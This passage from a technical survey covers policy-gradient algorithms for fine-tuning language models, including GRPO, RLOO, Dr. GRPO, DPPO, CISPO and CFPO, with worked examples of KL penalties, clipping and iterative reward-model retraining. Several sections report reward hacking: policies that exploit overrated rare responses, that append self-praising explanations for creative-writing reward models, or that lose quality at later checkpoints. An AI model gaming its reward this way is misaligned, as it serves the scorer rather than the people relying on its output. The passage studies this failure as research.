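In tests on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than repeatedly sampling answers and training only on the correct ones. A variant that scored each step of a solution did better still. This variant normalises the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This restores some of the credit assignment that a value model provides, but it needs a reward model that can score unfinished solutions.

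### A KL penalty in the loss

InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, which made it part of the advantage. To keep the advantage simple, Shao and colleagues put the penalty directly in the loss. For each token, let u be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. GRPO estimates the divergence as

k3 = u − 1 − log u

Under the current policy, u averages 1, so u − 1 averages zero. The estimate, known as k3, therefore has the same average as −log u, the log-ratio that earlier systems used, known as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative. For a token with a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy and 0.13 under the current one, k1 is 0.26 and k3 is 0.03. If the current probability is 0.07, k1 is −0.36 and k3 is 0.07.

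Training uses the gradient of this estimate, however, and an estimate can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − u) ∇log π, and averaging over the policy's tokens leaves

−Σ π_ref ∇log π

For a one-token response, this is the gradient of D(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two policies in the intended divergence, D(π ‖ π_ref). The swapped version mainly penalizes the policy for no longer writing things the reference policy would write, whereas the intended one mainly penalizes it for writing things the reference policy would hardly ever write.

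A policy with two possible responses, A and B, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, β is 0.1, and training follows the exact gradient without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the probability of A after training converges.

| Probability of A under the reference policy | With the intended penalty | With GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
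| 50% | 99.995% | 95% |
| One in a million | 2% | 90% |

When both responses are common under the reference policy, GRPO's penalty leaves B with a much higher probability, which would make it easier to recover if favoring A turned out to be a mistake. But when the reward model overrates a response that the reference policy almost never produces, like the gibberish in the GPT-2 experiments, GRPO's penalty lets that response dominate the policy's output. Preventing this is arguably the main purpose of the penalty when the reward is learned.

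A penalty in the loss also leaves out an early token's effect on drift later in the response, which a penalty in the reward captures because the reward credited to each token includes the penalties on later tokens.

GRPO's KL penalty is the biased but stable version tested by Shah and colleagues. The unbiased version, which puts k1 in the reward, produced models that did better on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiments could not show which penalty better prevents overoptimisation of a learned reward model.

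*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a way to fix the token-level gradient without moving the penalty. It keeps the value of k3 but uses the gradient of another estimate, k2 = ½(log u)². That gradient is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which has the correct average when the samples come from the current policy. Other algorithms avoid the problem by putting k1 in the reward. *SeRL* (2025) notes that REINFORCE++ and RLOO (described next) both do this.

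### Leave-one-out baselines

The proof that a baseline adds no bias requires it to be independent of the sampled response. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule slightly, because it includes the response's own score. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses instead:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other scores) / (G − 1)

The response that scored 1.2 has an advantage of 0.8, because the others average 0.4. The next table compares three ways of computing advantages for the original group and for the top and bottom responses in the group with close scores.

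| Group | Score | Mean subtracted | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| Original | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| Original | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 1.2 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +1.60 |
| Close | 0.600 | −0.0015 | −0.0020 | −1.34 |
| Close | 0.603 | +0.0015 | +0.0020 | +1.34 |

The RLOO advantages are 4/3 times the mean-subtracted ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows algebraically that the factor is always G/(G − 1). Including a response's own score in the mean therefore only shrinks the update by a fixed proportion, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, conclude that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in computing GRPO's advantages that changes what the policy optimises.

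*Back to Basics* compared RLOO with PPO, using reward models trained on human preferences. The policies had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were TL;DR summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The paper measured how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to reference responses from the dataset.

| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
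| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO's extra responses cannot explain the whole gap, since REINFORCE with a simple moving average also beat PPO. But PPO may have performed unusually badly here. Its Llama policy's dialogue replies averaged 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses. In preliminary runs, PPO's reward also fell as λ dropped from 1 towards 0, so bias from the value model may explain part of the difference.

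The same experiments also added random noise to the reward model's scores. RLOO lost less reward than a method that trained only on the highest-scoring response in each group. This is plausible because picking the maximum tends to select a response whose score was raised by the noise. A reward model's consistent mistakes would be a harder test, since averaging over responses does not remove them.

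### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced two biases in GRPO to its divisions by the standard deviation and by response length. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

The length bias arises because GRPO averages over the tokens in each response. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Per token, GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less and reinforces short correct answers more. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length.

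Liu and colleagues tested the change by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward. Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but they kept growing only under GRPO once the reward began to level off. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

Liu and colleagues found the same length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. In a comparison between PPO and GRPO, both methods can therefore have this bias, even though PPO's published formula does not divide by length.

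Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different bias, in how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick derived its exact size for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

GRPO's update is s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times a direction that points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones. If the advantages were not divided by s, the update would be s² times the same direction.

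| Correct answers out of 8 | Update size with division | Update size without division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts counts 66% as much as an evenly split one when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, and 44% as much when they are not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. This is true of single responses, since the only wrong answer in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65. But the group as a whole produces a smaller update than an evenly split one.

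The extra weight on hard prompts may even be useful. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. For right-or-wrong rewards, whether to divide by the standard deviation therefore depends partly on which prompts one wants to improve.

The case for removing the division by the standard deviation is stronger with a learned reward. When eight answers are all correct or all wrong, a rule-based checker gives them equal scores and the policy does not change. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a large collection of problems with known solve rates. A learned reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so GRPO makes a full-sized update from small differences that may mean nothing.

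Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model scores A just 0.001 points higher. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 and no division, the probability of A would settle at 50.6%, but with the division and groups of 64, it would rise above 99%. The penalty normally prevents a large change for a negligible gain, but the division rescales the rewards so that a tiny gain counts as much as a large one.

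Liu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty by setting β to zero, because a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. A method that works without the penalty on mathematics problems may therefore fail when a reward model provides the score.

### Other ways to compare responses

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO's normalisation favours the most common preferences when users want different things. Their method instead normalises each reward using a running mean and standard deviation for the same type of user. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted which of four films a user would watch next with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. But if developers replaced the reward model, the running statistics would still reflect the old scores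 for a while, a problem GRPO avoids by using only the current group of responses.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced absolute scores with comparisons between responses. They report that policies trained on ordinary reward models for creative writing often append a long explanation of how well the text meets the request, even when it does not. Their algorithm picks one response from each group at random, and a language model compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise.

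In their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, this approach resisted reward hacking better than GRPO with an ordinary reward model. However, they changed the reward model and the algorithm together, so the improvement may have come mostly from the better judge. Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 can exaggerate a trivial difference, as GRPO does. Jia and colleagues reduce this risk by counting a win only if the judge prefers the response in every one of several votes.

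### Group baselines and value models compared

Two recent comparisons that used models to judge quality have opposite conclusions. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce less biased text. The reward model learned from judgments by three commercial language models. Lower is better for the two toxicity scores, and higher is better for the other two tests.

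| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity | 0.0293 | 0.0268 | 0.0243 | 0.0140 | 0.0124 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | 0.0282 | 0.0262 | 0.0242 | 0.0198 | 0.0115 |
| BBQ, avoiding stereotypes | 27.5% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| TruthfulQA, factual questions | 38.4% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 41.4% |

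GRPO with groups of four beat PPO on every test, though barely on TruthfulQA. With groups of two, it beat PPO only on the toxicity tests. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so the update does not depend on how much higher one response scores. Larger groups preserve some of this information.

Reddy and colleagues blame PPO's weaker results on the value model, whose loss fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 during training. They argue that rewards are hard to predict because bias is subjective. But the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the loss is the usual squared error, always predicting the average reward would have given a loss of only about 0.02. The value model had probably not even learned the average, which suggests poor settings rather than an impossible task. GRPO also trained on several responses to each prompt, so the two methods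 did not train on the same number of responses.

In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pursue a goal in a conversation without damaging the relationship. A reward model generated yes-or-no criteria for each reply, such as whether it made progress towards the goal or showed sensitivity to the other person, and checked whether the reply met them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO reached its goals 9.9 percentage points more often than one trained with GRPO on the same rewards. It also scored 0.08 higher on relationships, on a scale from −1 to 1.

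They attribute the difference to how much conversations diverge. Suppose that by the fifth turn, one conversation is heading for a final reward of 0.9 and another for 0.2, so the group averages 0.55. A good reply in the second conversation then raises its final reward to 0.4. Measured against the group mean, the reply has an advantage of −0.15, even though it improved the conversation. An accurate value model would have predicted 0.2, and using that as the baseline gives the reply an advantage of +0.2.

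The group mean is unbiased in this example, because a worse reply at the same point would have received an even lower advantage. But it is noisier, and Wang and colleagues show that the extra noise grows with the square of the difference between the baseline and the true expected reward at each turn. Such differences have more chances to arise in longer conversations.

Differences between tasks may therefore explain much of the disagreement. A single short reply leaves little for a value model to track, so the group average is a good baseline that takes little compute. An accurate value model helps more in a long conversation. The tests by Qi and colleagues on open-ended answers, in which the group baseline eventually caught up, fell somewhere in between.

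GRPO's formula lets it adopt a new reward model from the first batch, but neither of the two new comparisons replaced the reward model during training, so they do not show how much this helps in practice. It might help little if the value model needed only a brief refit, or a great deal if developers retrained the reward model every few batches.

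## Divergence limits in 2026 and what clipping fails to restrain

GRPO, like PPO, clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, argues that this ratio is a poor measure of change in a language model, because most tokens in its huge vocabulary are very unlikely. The paper's alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits how much probability moves instead of the factor by which a token's probability changes.

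### Ratios and moved probability

Suppose an update raises a good token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. The ratio of new to old probability is 10, far outside the interval of 0.8 to 1.2 that a clip width of 0.2 allows, although the probability has changed by only 0.0009. Another update lowers a bad token's probability from 0.9 to 0.75. The ratio is 0.83, which is inside the interval, but the probability has changed by 0.15, over 160 times as much as in the first update.

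Total variation captures this difference. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens:

D = ½ Σ | π_new(token) − π_old(token) |

The total variation distance between the old and new policies equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A rare token with a ratio of 10 adds little to that average because the old policy rarely draws it. Clipping applies to each drawn token separately, so it can remove the rare token's gradient because of its ratio, even though the token barely affects the distance.

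The table compares clipping with two of DPPO's limits, one on total variation and one on KL divergence. The rare token has a positive advantage, and the other two tokens have negative advantages.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Clipping at 0.2 | Probability moved | Total-variation limit of 0.15 | KL limit of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 | Blocks | 0.0009 | Allows | Allows |
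| 0.9 to 0.75 | 0.83 | Allows | 0.15 | Just allows | Blocks |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows | 0.19 | Blocks | Blocks |

### A bound for language models

TRPO's guarantee needs a discount rate below 1. Language models usually train without discounting, which makes the penalty in that guarantee infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound that depends on the length of the response instead:

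J(new) − J(old) ≥ L(new) − 2ξT(T − 1) · D_max²

- J is the expected reward, so the left side is the true improvement.
- L(new) is the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples. It is the average of R(y) · Σ (ρ_t − 1), where R(y) is the response's reward and the sum runs over its tokens.
- ξ is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign.
- T is the maximum number of tokens.
- D_max is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token probabilities, over all possible contexts.

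L adds up the effects of changing each token on its own, so it omits the combined effect of changing one token and also changing what follows it. Each omitted effect involves two changes, so the deduction grows with the square of D_max and with the number of pairs of tokens.

For 1,000-token responses and rewards between −1 and 1, the deduction is 1,998,000 × D_max². Even at D_max = 0.001, it is about 2, the whole range of possible rewards. DPPO's thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 are far too loose for the guarantee to apply, so the bound supports using total variation as the measure but is little help in deciding where to set the limit.

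A second version replaces the worst case with an average:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L(new) − 4ξ · D_sum

D_sum is the total variation summed over a response's tokens, averaged over the old policy's responses. The second bound suits long responses better because one unusual context no longer dominates it. But L cannot exceed 2ξ · D_sum, which is half the deduction, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound therefore limits how much harm an update can do but cannot guarantee an improvement.

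### How DPPO works

DPPO can use GRPO's advantages and differs in how it decides which tokens to leave out of the update. For each token in the batch, it follows these steps:

1. Record the token's probability when the old policy samples it.
2. Before each gradient step, compute the probability under the current policy and the ratio ρ.
3. Estimate the divergence between the two policies at that point in the text.
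4. Drop the token's gradient if the divergence exceeds the threshold and the ratio has already moved in the direction the advantage favours, above 1 for a good token or below 1 for a bad one.
5. Otherwise, use the ordinary objective ρA.

Computing the exact divergence would take too much memory, because it would require storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The simplest approximation considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation then reduces to the change in the sampled token's probability.

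Like clipping, this shortcut can miss probability shifts among tokens that were not sampled. In the earlier example, the sampled token's probability stayed at 0.10 while the other two changed drastically, so the binary estimate is zero even though the true total variation is 0.499. A second approximation tracks the 20 most likely tokens individually and would detect the change. In mathematics training, though, the two approximations performed about equally well.

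Like clipping, DPPO drops a gradient only after a token has moved too far, so one large step can still overshoot.

### Stale samples and mismatched software

Divergence limits on each batch matter more when the samples come from a policy that differs from the one being trained, and two trends have widened that gap. The first is staleness, which has grown because long reasoning is slow to generate, so developers take many gradient steps per batch or let older copies of the policy keep generating during training. *DAPO* (2025) took 16 gradient steps per round of generation, compared with four per batch for GPT-2 in 2019.

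Data reuse also affects stability. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained 80 small models and found that about eight passes over the same samples made GRPO unstable. Splitting a batch into as many as eight parts, with one update per part, did not cause collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes, a number that was otherwise safe.

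The second trend is the mismatch between the software that samples text and the software that computes gradients. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical parameters in both programs and found that probability ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while total variation stayed stable. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training software gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before training has changed anything, so clipping can remove a good token from the first gradient step.

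Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially prone to numerical problems. Lambert notes that two of the fixes described below, GSPO and CISPO, came from organisations training large models of this type. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that a difference in precision between MiniMax's two programs kept the reward from rising until engineers corrected it.

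Many training systems handle the mismatch between the sampling and training software by recomputing the old policy's probabilities in the training software and measuring the ratio from those. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, but the limit no longer accounts for the mismatch. In DPPO's tests, a run that was stable with the probabilities recorded during sampling collapsed with recomputed ones. Using the recorded probabilities also reduces training computation by about a quarter.

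### What the DPPO experiments found

The first experiments used a test from earlier research on the mismatch between sampling and training software. It consisted of 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. Training with importance weighting but no trust region collapsed even at a tiny learning rate, and the mismatch between the two programs grew as training went on. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached a nearly perfect reward.

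To find the cause of the collapse, the researchers started from the unstable method and added the smallest restriction that would stabilise it. They only had to block updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. The paper suggests that severely penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage what the model has learned.

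Another experiment removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster. Many of the tokens that clipping had blocked were numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often matter in a solution. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy varied but hardly sped up learning, while removing only the lower limit led to fast early progress, after which the policy lost variety and its reward fell.

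The largest experiments used Qwen models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one of them. DPPO also outperformed methods that used router replay, which makes the training software send each token through the same subnetworks that the sampling software used.

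These results are stronger evidence for loosening the limit on rare tokens than for tightening it on common ones. Most of the large runs used a total-variation threshold of 0.2, while GRPO's clipping blocked relative decreases of more than 20%. Since no probability exceeds 1, an absolute decrease of more than 0.2 is always a relative decrease of more than 20%, so at that threshold DPPO allows every decrease that clipping allows. Thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 also performed about equally well in a separate test, so restraining common tokens more tightly seems to have added little.

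### Asymmetric clipping, sequence ratios and other repairs

*DAPO* keeps clipping but raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the usual limit, a token with positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. The higher limit lets the first token rise only slightly further, to 0.0128. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Raising the upper limit preserved variety in a 32-billion-parameter model's responses and increased its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. Most of the system's improvement from 30% to 50% came from other changes, such as discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

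Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses. As *HISPO* (2026) explains, it takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and gives every token that same weight:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

The rationale, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), is that the reward also applies to the whole response. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 10 and the rest are unchanged, s is only 1.0023, so a single noisy token no longer triggers clipping. But a damaging change to one common token would be just as hard to detect. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO often needs narrow clip limits, which can slow learning. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weight s and kept the clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit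 probably comes from choosing which responses to leave out.

MiniMax's method, CISPO, never drops a token. It caps the ratio and uses the result only as a weight:

gradient = min(ρ, cap) · A · ∇log π

MiniMax found that rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning, lost their gradients after the first of 16 rounds of updates on each batch. With CISPO, these words keep contributing to the gradient. *MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO, tested on a 32-billion-parameter model, matched DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME in half as many steps.

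Evidence conflicts on whether CISPO is stable. It collapsed in DPPO's small test and in one of the five large configurations. In the large runs, all methods capped the weight at 5, so CISPO and DPPO differed only in whether they blocked large moves. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent algorithms, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes its use in later models. MiniMax had already fixed its precision problem, whereas DPPO's small test deliberately used low-precision arithmetic to expose instability. CISPO may therefore be safe when the two programs agree closely.

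Çağatan and colleagues replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty. Their method, CFPO, maximises

L = ρA − (|A| / 2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. The gradient therefore weakens as the ratio approaches the limit and pulls the ratio back once it passes the limit, where clipping gives no gradient. In mathematics training, CFPO was about as accurate as GRPO on most tests and remained stable over more passes through the same samples. But with two of the three model sizes, it did worse on GSM8K and broke down at 16 passes. CFPO also still depends on the ratio, so it can strongly oppose a small change in probability. For the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, the slope is −44, whereas clipping gives no gradient.

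Two other methods adjust how clipping treats particular tokens. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, let clipped tokens keep a gradient, but with the weight fixed at the edge of the interval. They report better and more stable results than with DAPO's wider upper limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, made the clip width depend on the advantage and on the share p of correct answers in the group:

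width = 0.2 + 0.1 · tanh(A) + 0.1 · 4p(1 − p)

The rule gives a width of 0.34 to a lone correct answer in a group of eight and 0.14 to a lone wrong one. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% on four mathematics tests, compared with 48.7% for DAPO-style clipping and 47.1% for GRPO. The rule could backfire with a learned reward, because an answer that the reward model badly overrates also has a large advantage, so its probability would be allowed to change the most.

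### Hidden pessimism in off-policy training

Some recent methods make no attempt to correct for stale samples and still work well. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, argue that these methods aim for a more cautious policy than their formulas suggest. The objective they analysed has no importance weights. For each response sampled from the old policy, it is

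A · log π(y | x) − (β/2) · [ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) ]²

Let w be the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. At the optimum,

log w + τw = A/β,

where τ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If τ is zero, w grows exponentially with the advantage, as under an ordinary KL penalty. If τ is positive, w grows much more slowly for large advantages, and Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimistic.

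For example, let β = 1 and τ = 1. A response with an advantage of 1 keeps its old probability. If the reward model overrates a rare response by 5 points, giving it an advantage of 6, its probability rises to 4.5 times its old value. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the same error would multiply its relative weight by 148.

The baseline decides which case applies. A constant added to every advantage does not cancel out here, because the samples come from the old policy, so it changes the policy that training aims for. Sakhi and colleagues use

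A = r − (group mean) + β,

which guarantees that τ is at least 1. An earlier method, OAPL, has a baseline that makes τ negative for finite groups, so in theory it is more aggressive than an ordinary KL penalty. Its developers used a separate, larger β to compute the advantages, which moves the target back towards the cautious case.

Sakhi and colleagues tested their version on an 8-billion-parameter model, using samples from policies 32 to 256 steps old. Their version stayed stable throughout, while OAPL often became unstable with older samples or a small β. This supports their account of the baseline, but they compared only these two methods, so the results do not show that pessimism explains the success of off-policy training in general.

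Tight divergence limits can also waste data. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters repeatedly on responses to the same 1,000 prompts. The models needed dozens of gradient steps to learn what they could from the batch, but long training made the policy drift and its responses less varied. Tightening the KL limit only lowered the best performance. They therefore trained one copy of the policy with weak limits, then used its token probabilities as rewards to train the original policy under ordinary clipping. The policy trained this way did as well as the copy or better with much less KL divergence, so much of the copy's divergence had been unnecessary.

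### Limits per batch when the reward is learned

Nearly all of these comparisons used mathematics problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* avoided a reward model because policies tend to exploit one. MiniMax used learned rewards for open-ended questions in its full training run, but compared CISPO with other algorithms only on mathematics. Two of the methods, DPPO and CFPO, have been tested with a learned reward in controlled experiments.

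*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and used AlpacaEval as an outside check. In AlpacaEval, another language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Policy | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
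|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

The win rates are from step 150. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. DPPO made better use of the reward model at first, but its limit on each batch did not prevent later overoptimisation. The researchers used AlpacaEval to choose the checkpoint, so 80.9% is probably somewhat too high.

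Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO advantages and a learned reward, using either clipping or their quadratic penalty. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability.

| Limit per batch | KL penalty | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
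| Before training | – | 3.5% | 5.2% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Clipping | Yes | 18.2% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| Clipping | No | 16.4% | 8.2% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| Quadratic | Yes | 17.1% | 11.3% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Quadratic | No | 16.1% | 11.6% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

Responses grew longer as the reward rose under clipping, but under CFPO's quadratic penalty their length stayed stable and the model kept more of its earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty. A stricter limit per batch can therefore reduce the harm from a flawed reward over a run of fixed length. But CFPO raised the reward more slowly, and Çağatan and colleagues did not compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The benefit might therefore be the same as that of stopping earlier, as it was for the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

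DPPO's limit could make a rare exploit spread faster. In the earlier example, a ratio limit of 1.2 per batch let a one-token response go from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to more than one half in 35 batches. If its probability could instead rise by 0.15 per batch, it would need only four. Larger increases would also help after the reward model is corrected, because a good response that has fallen to 1% could pass one half in four batches instead of 22. How soon new comparisons reach the reward model matters more when the policy can change this quickly.

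## Training the policy and the reward together, from iterative GRPO to evolving penalties

If a policy can change substantially within a few batches, the reward model has to be updated as the policy changes. Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models between rounds and restarted the policy each time. With DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues instead kept training both networks without restarting either, a method they called iterative GRPO.

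### Iterative GRPO

Each round has three steps:

1. Copy the current policy and use the copy as the new reference policy.
2. Train the policy with GRPO against the current reward model.
3. Sample responses from the new policy and train the reward model further on them, mixed with 10% older data.

The older data help the reward model retain what it learned from earlier responses. Because the labels came from checking final answers, a new round required no human judgments.

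Shao and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative GRPO on their 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose significantly on two mathematics tests, with most of the gain in the first round. Each round combined more training with a newer reward model and a newer reference policy, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the gain.

A separate test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model gives some evidence that fresh data helps. One version trained only on correct answers sampled from the starting model, and another on correct answers sampled from the current policy. They did about equally well at first, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later, when the policy had moved further from its starting point.

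### What a reference reset changes

Resetting the reference policy lets the policy move further. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β), so after a reset the next reweighting starts from the policy that the last round produced. If r₁ to r_k are the rewards in k successive rounds, and every round reaches its optimum, the result is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^([r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y)]/β)

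With a fixed reference policy, only the latest reward r_k would appear in the exponent. If the reward stays the same, k rounds with resets give the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k.

Suppose the reward model scores a worthless response 5 points above every other response, the original model produces it once in a million attempts, and β is 1. The table shows the probability of that response after each round.

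| Round | Fixed reference policy | Reference policy reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 77% |

With a fixed reference policy, the penalty keeps the exploit at 0.015% however long training continues. If the reference is reset between rounds, the same penalty only slows the exploit's growth, so the reward model has to improve before the third round.

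Resets also make the effects of past reward errors last longer. Suppose responses A and B start out equally likely, the reward model wrongly scores A one point higher for three rounds, and a corrected model then scores B one point higher. With a fixed reference policy and β = 1, the probability of A is 73% after the third round and 27% after the fourth. With resets, it is 95% after the third round and 88% after the fourth, and it returns to 50% only after the sixth.

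One advantage of this long memory is that errors that differ between reward models partly cancel. The sum in the exponent is k times the average of the k rewards, so the policy behaves as if it had trained on an ensemble of all the reward models so far. Errors common to all the models still add up in full, and iterative GRPO probably has many of these because each reward model is a further-trained copy of the last.

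These figures assume the intended KL penalty and that each round runs to its optimum. GRPO's own penalty and its division by the standard deviation would change them. But whatever the penalty, a reset removes the pull towards the original model.

### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to accept this loss of control. It measures a policy's response coverage by how many samples the policy needs, on average, to produce one of the best possible responses. A policy that gives a best response one time in six scores 6, and lower is better.

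Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which REINFORCE starts with a figure of at most 6. As training begins, the expected reward rises steadily, but the best response becomes exponentially rare and the gradient then almost vanishes. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. They call this coverage collapse, and it resembles the stalling on mediocre actions that Mei and Osband found.

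A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the best response from losing most of its probability. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, so it has a strong effect only after the probability has fallen very far. With β = 0.01, a best response that has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability gains only 0.01 × log 1000 ≈ 0.07 points from the penalty.

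Resets make it possible to use a strong penalty. Each round then aims for a policy close to the current one, which is an easier problem, and the small improvements add up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, then after T rounds

shortfall from the maximum reward ≤ β log(2C) / T,

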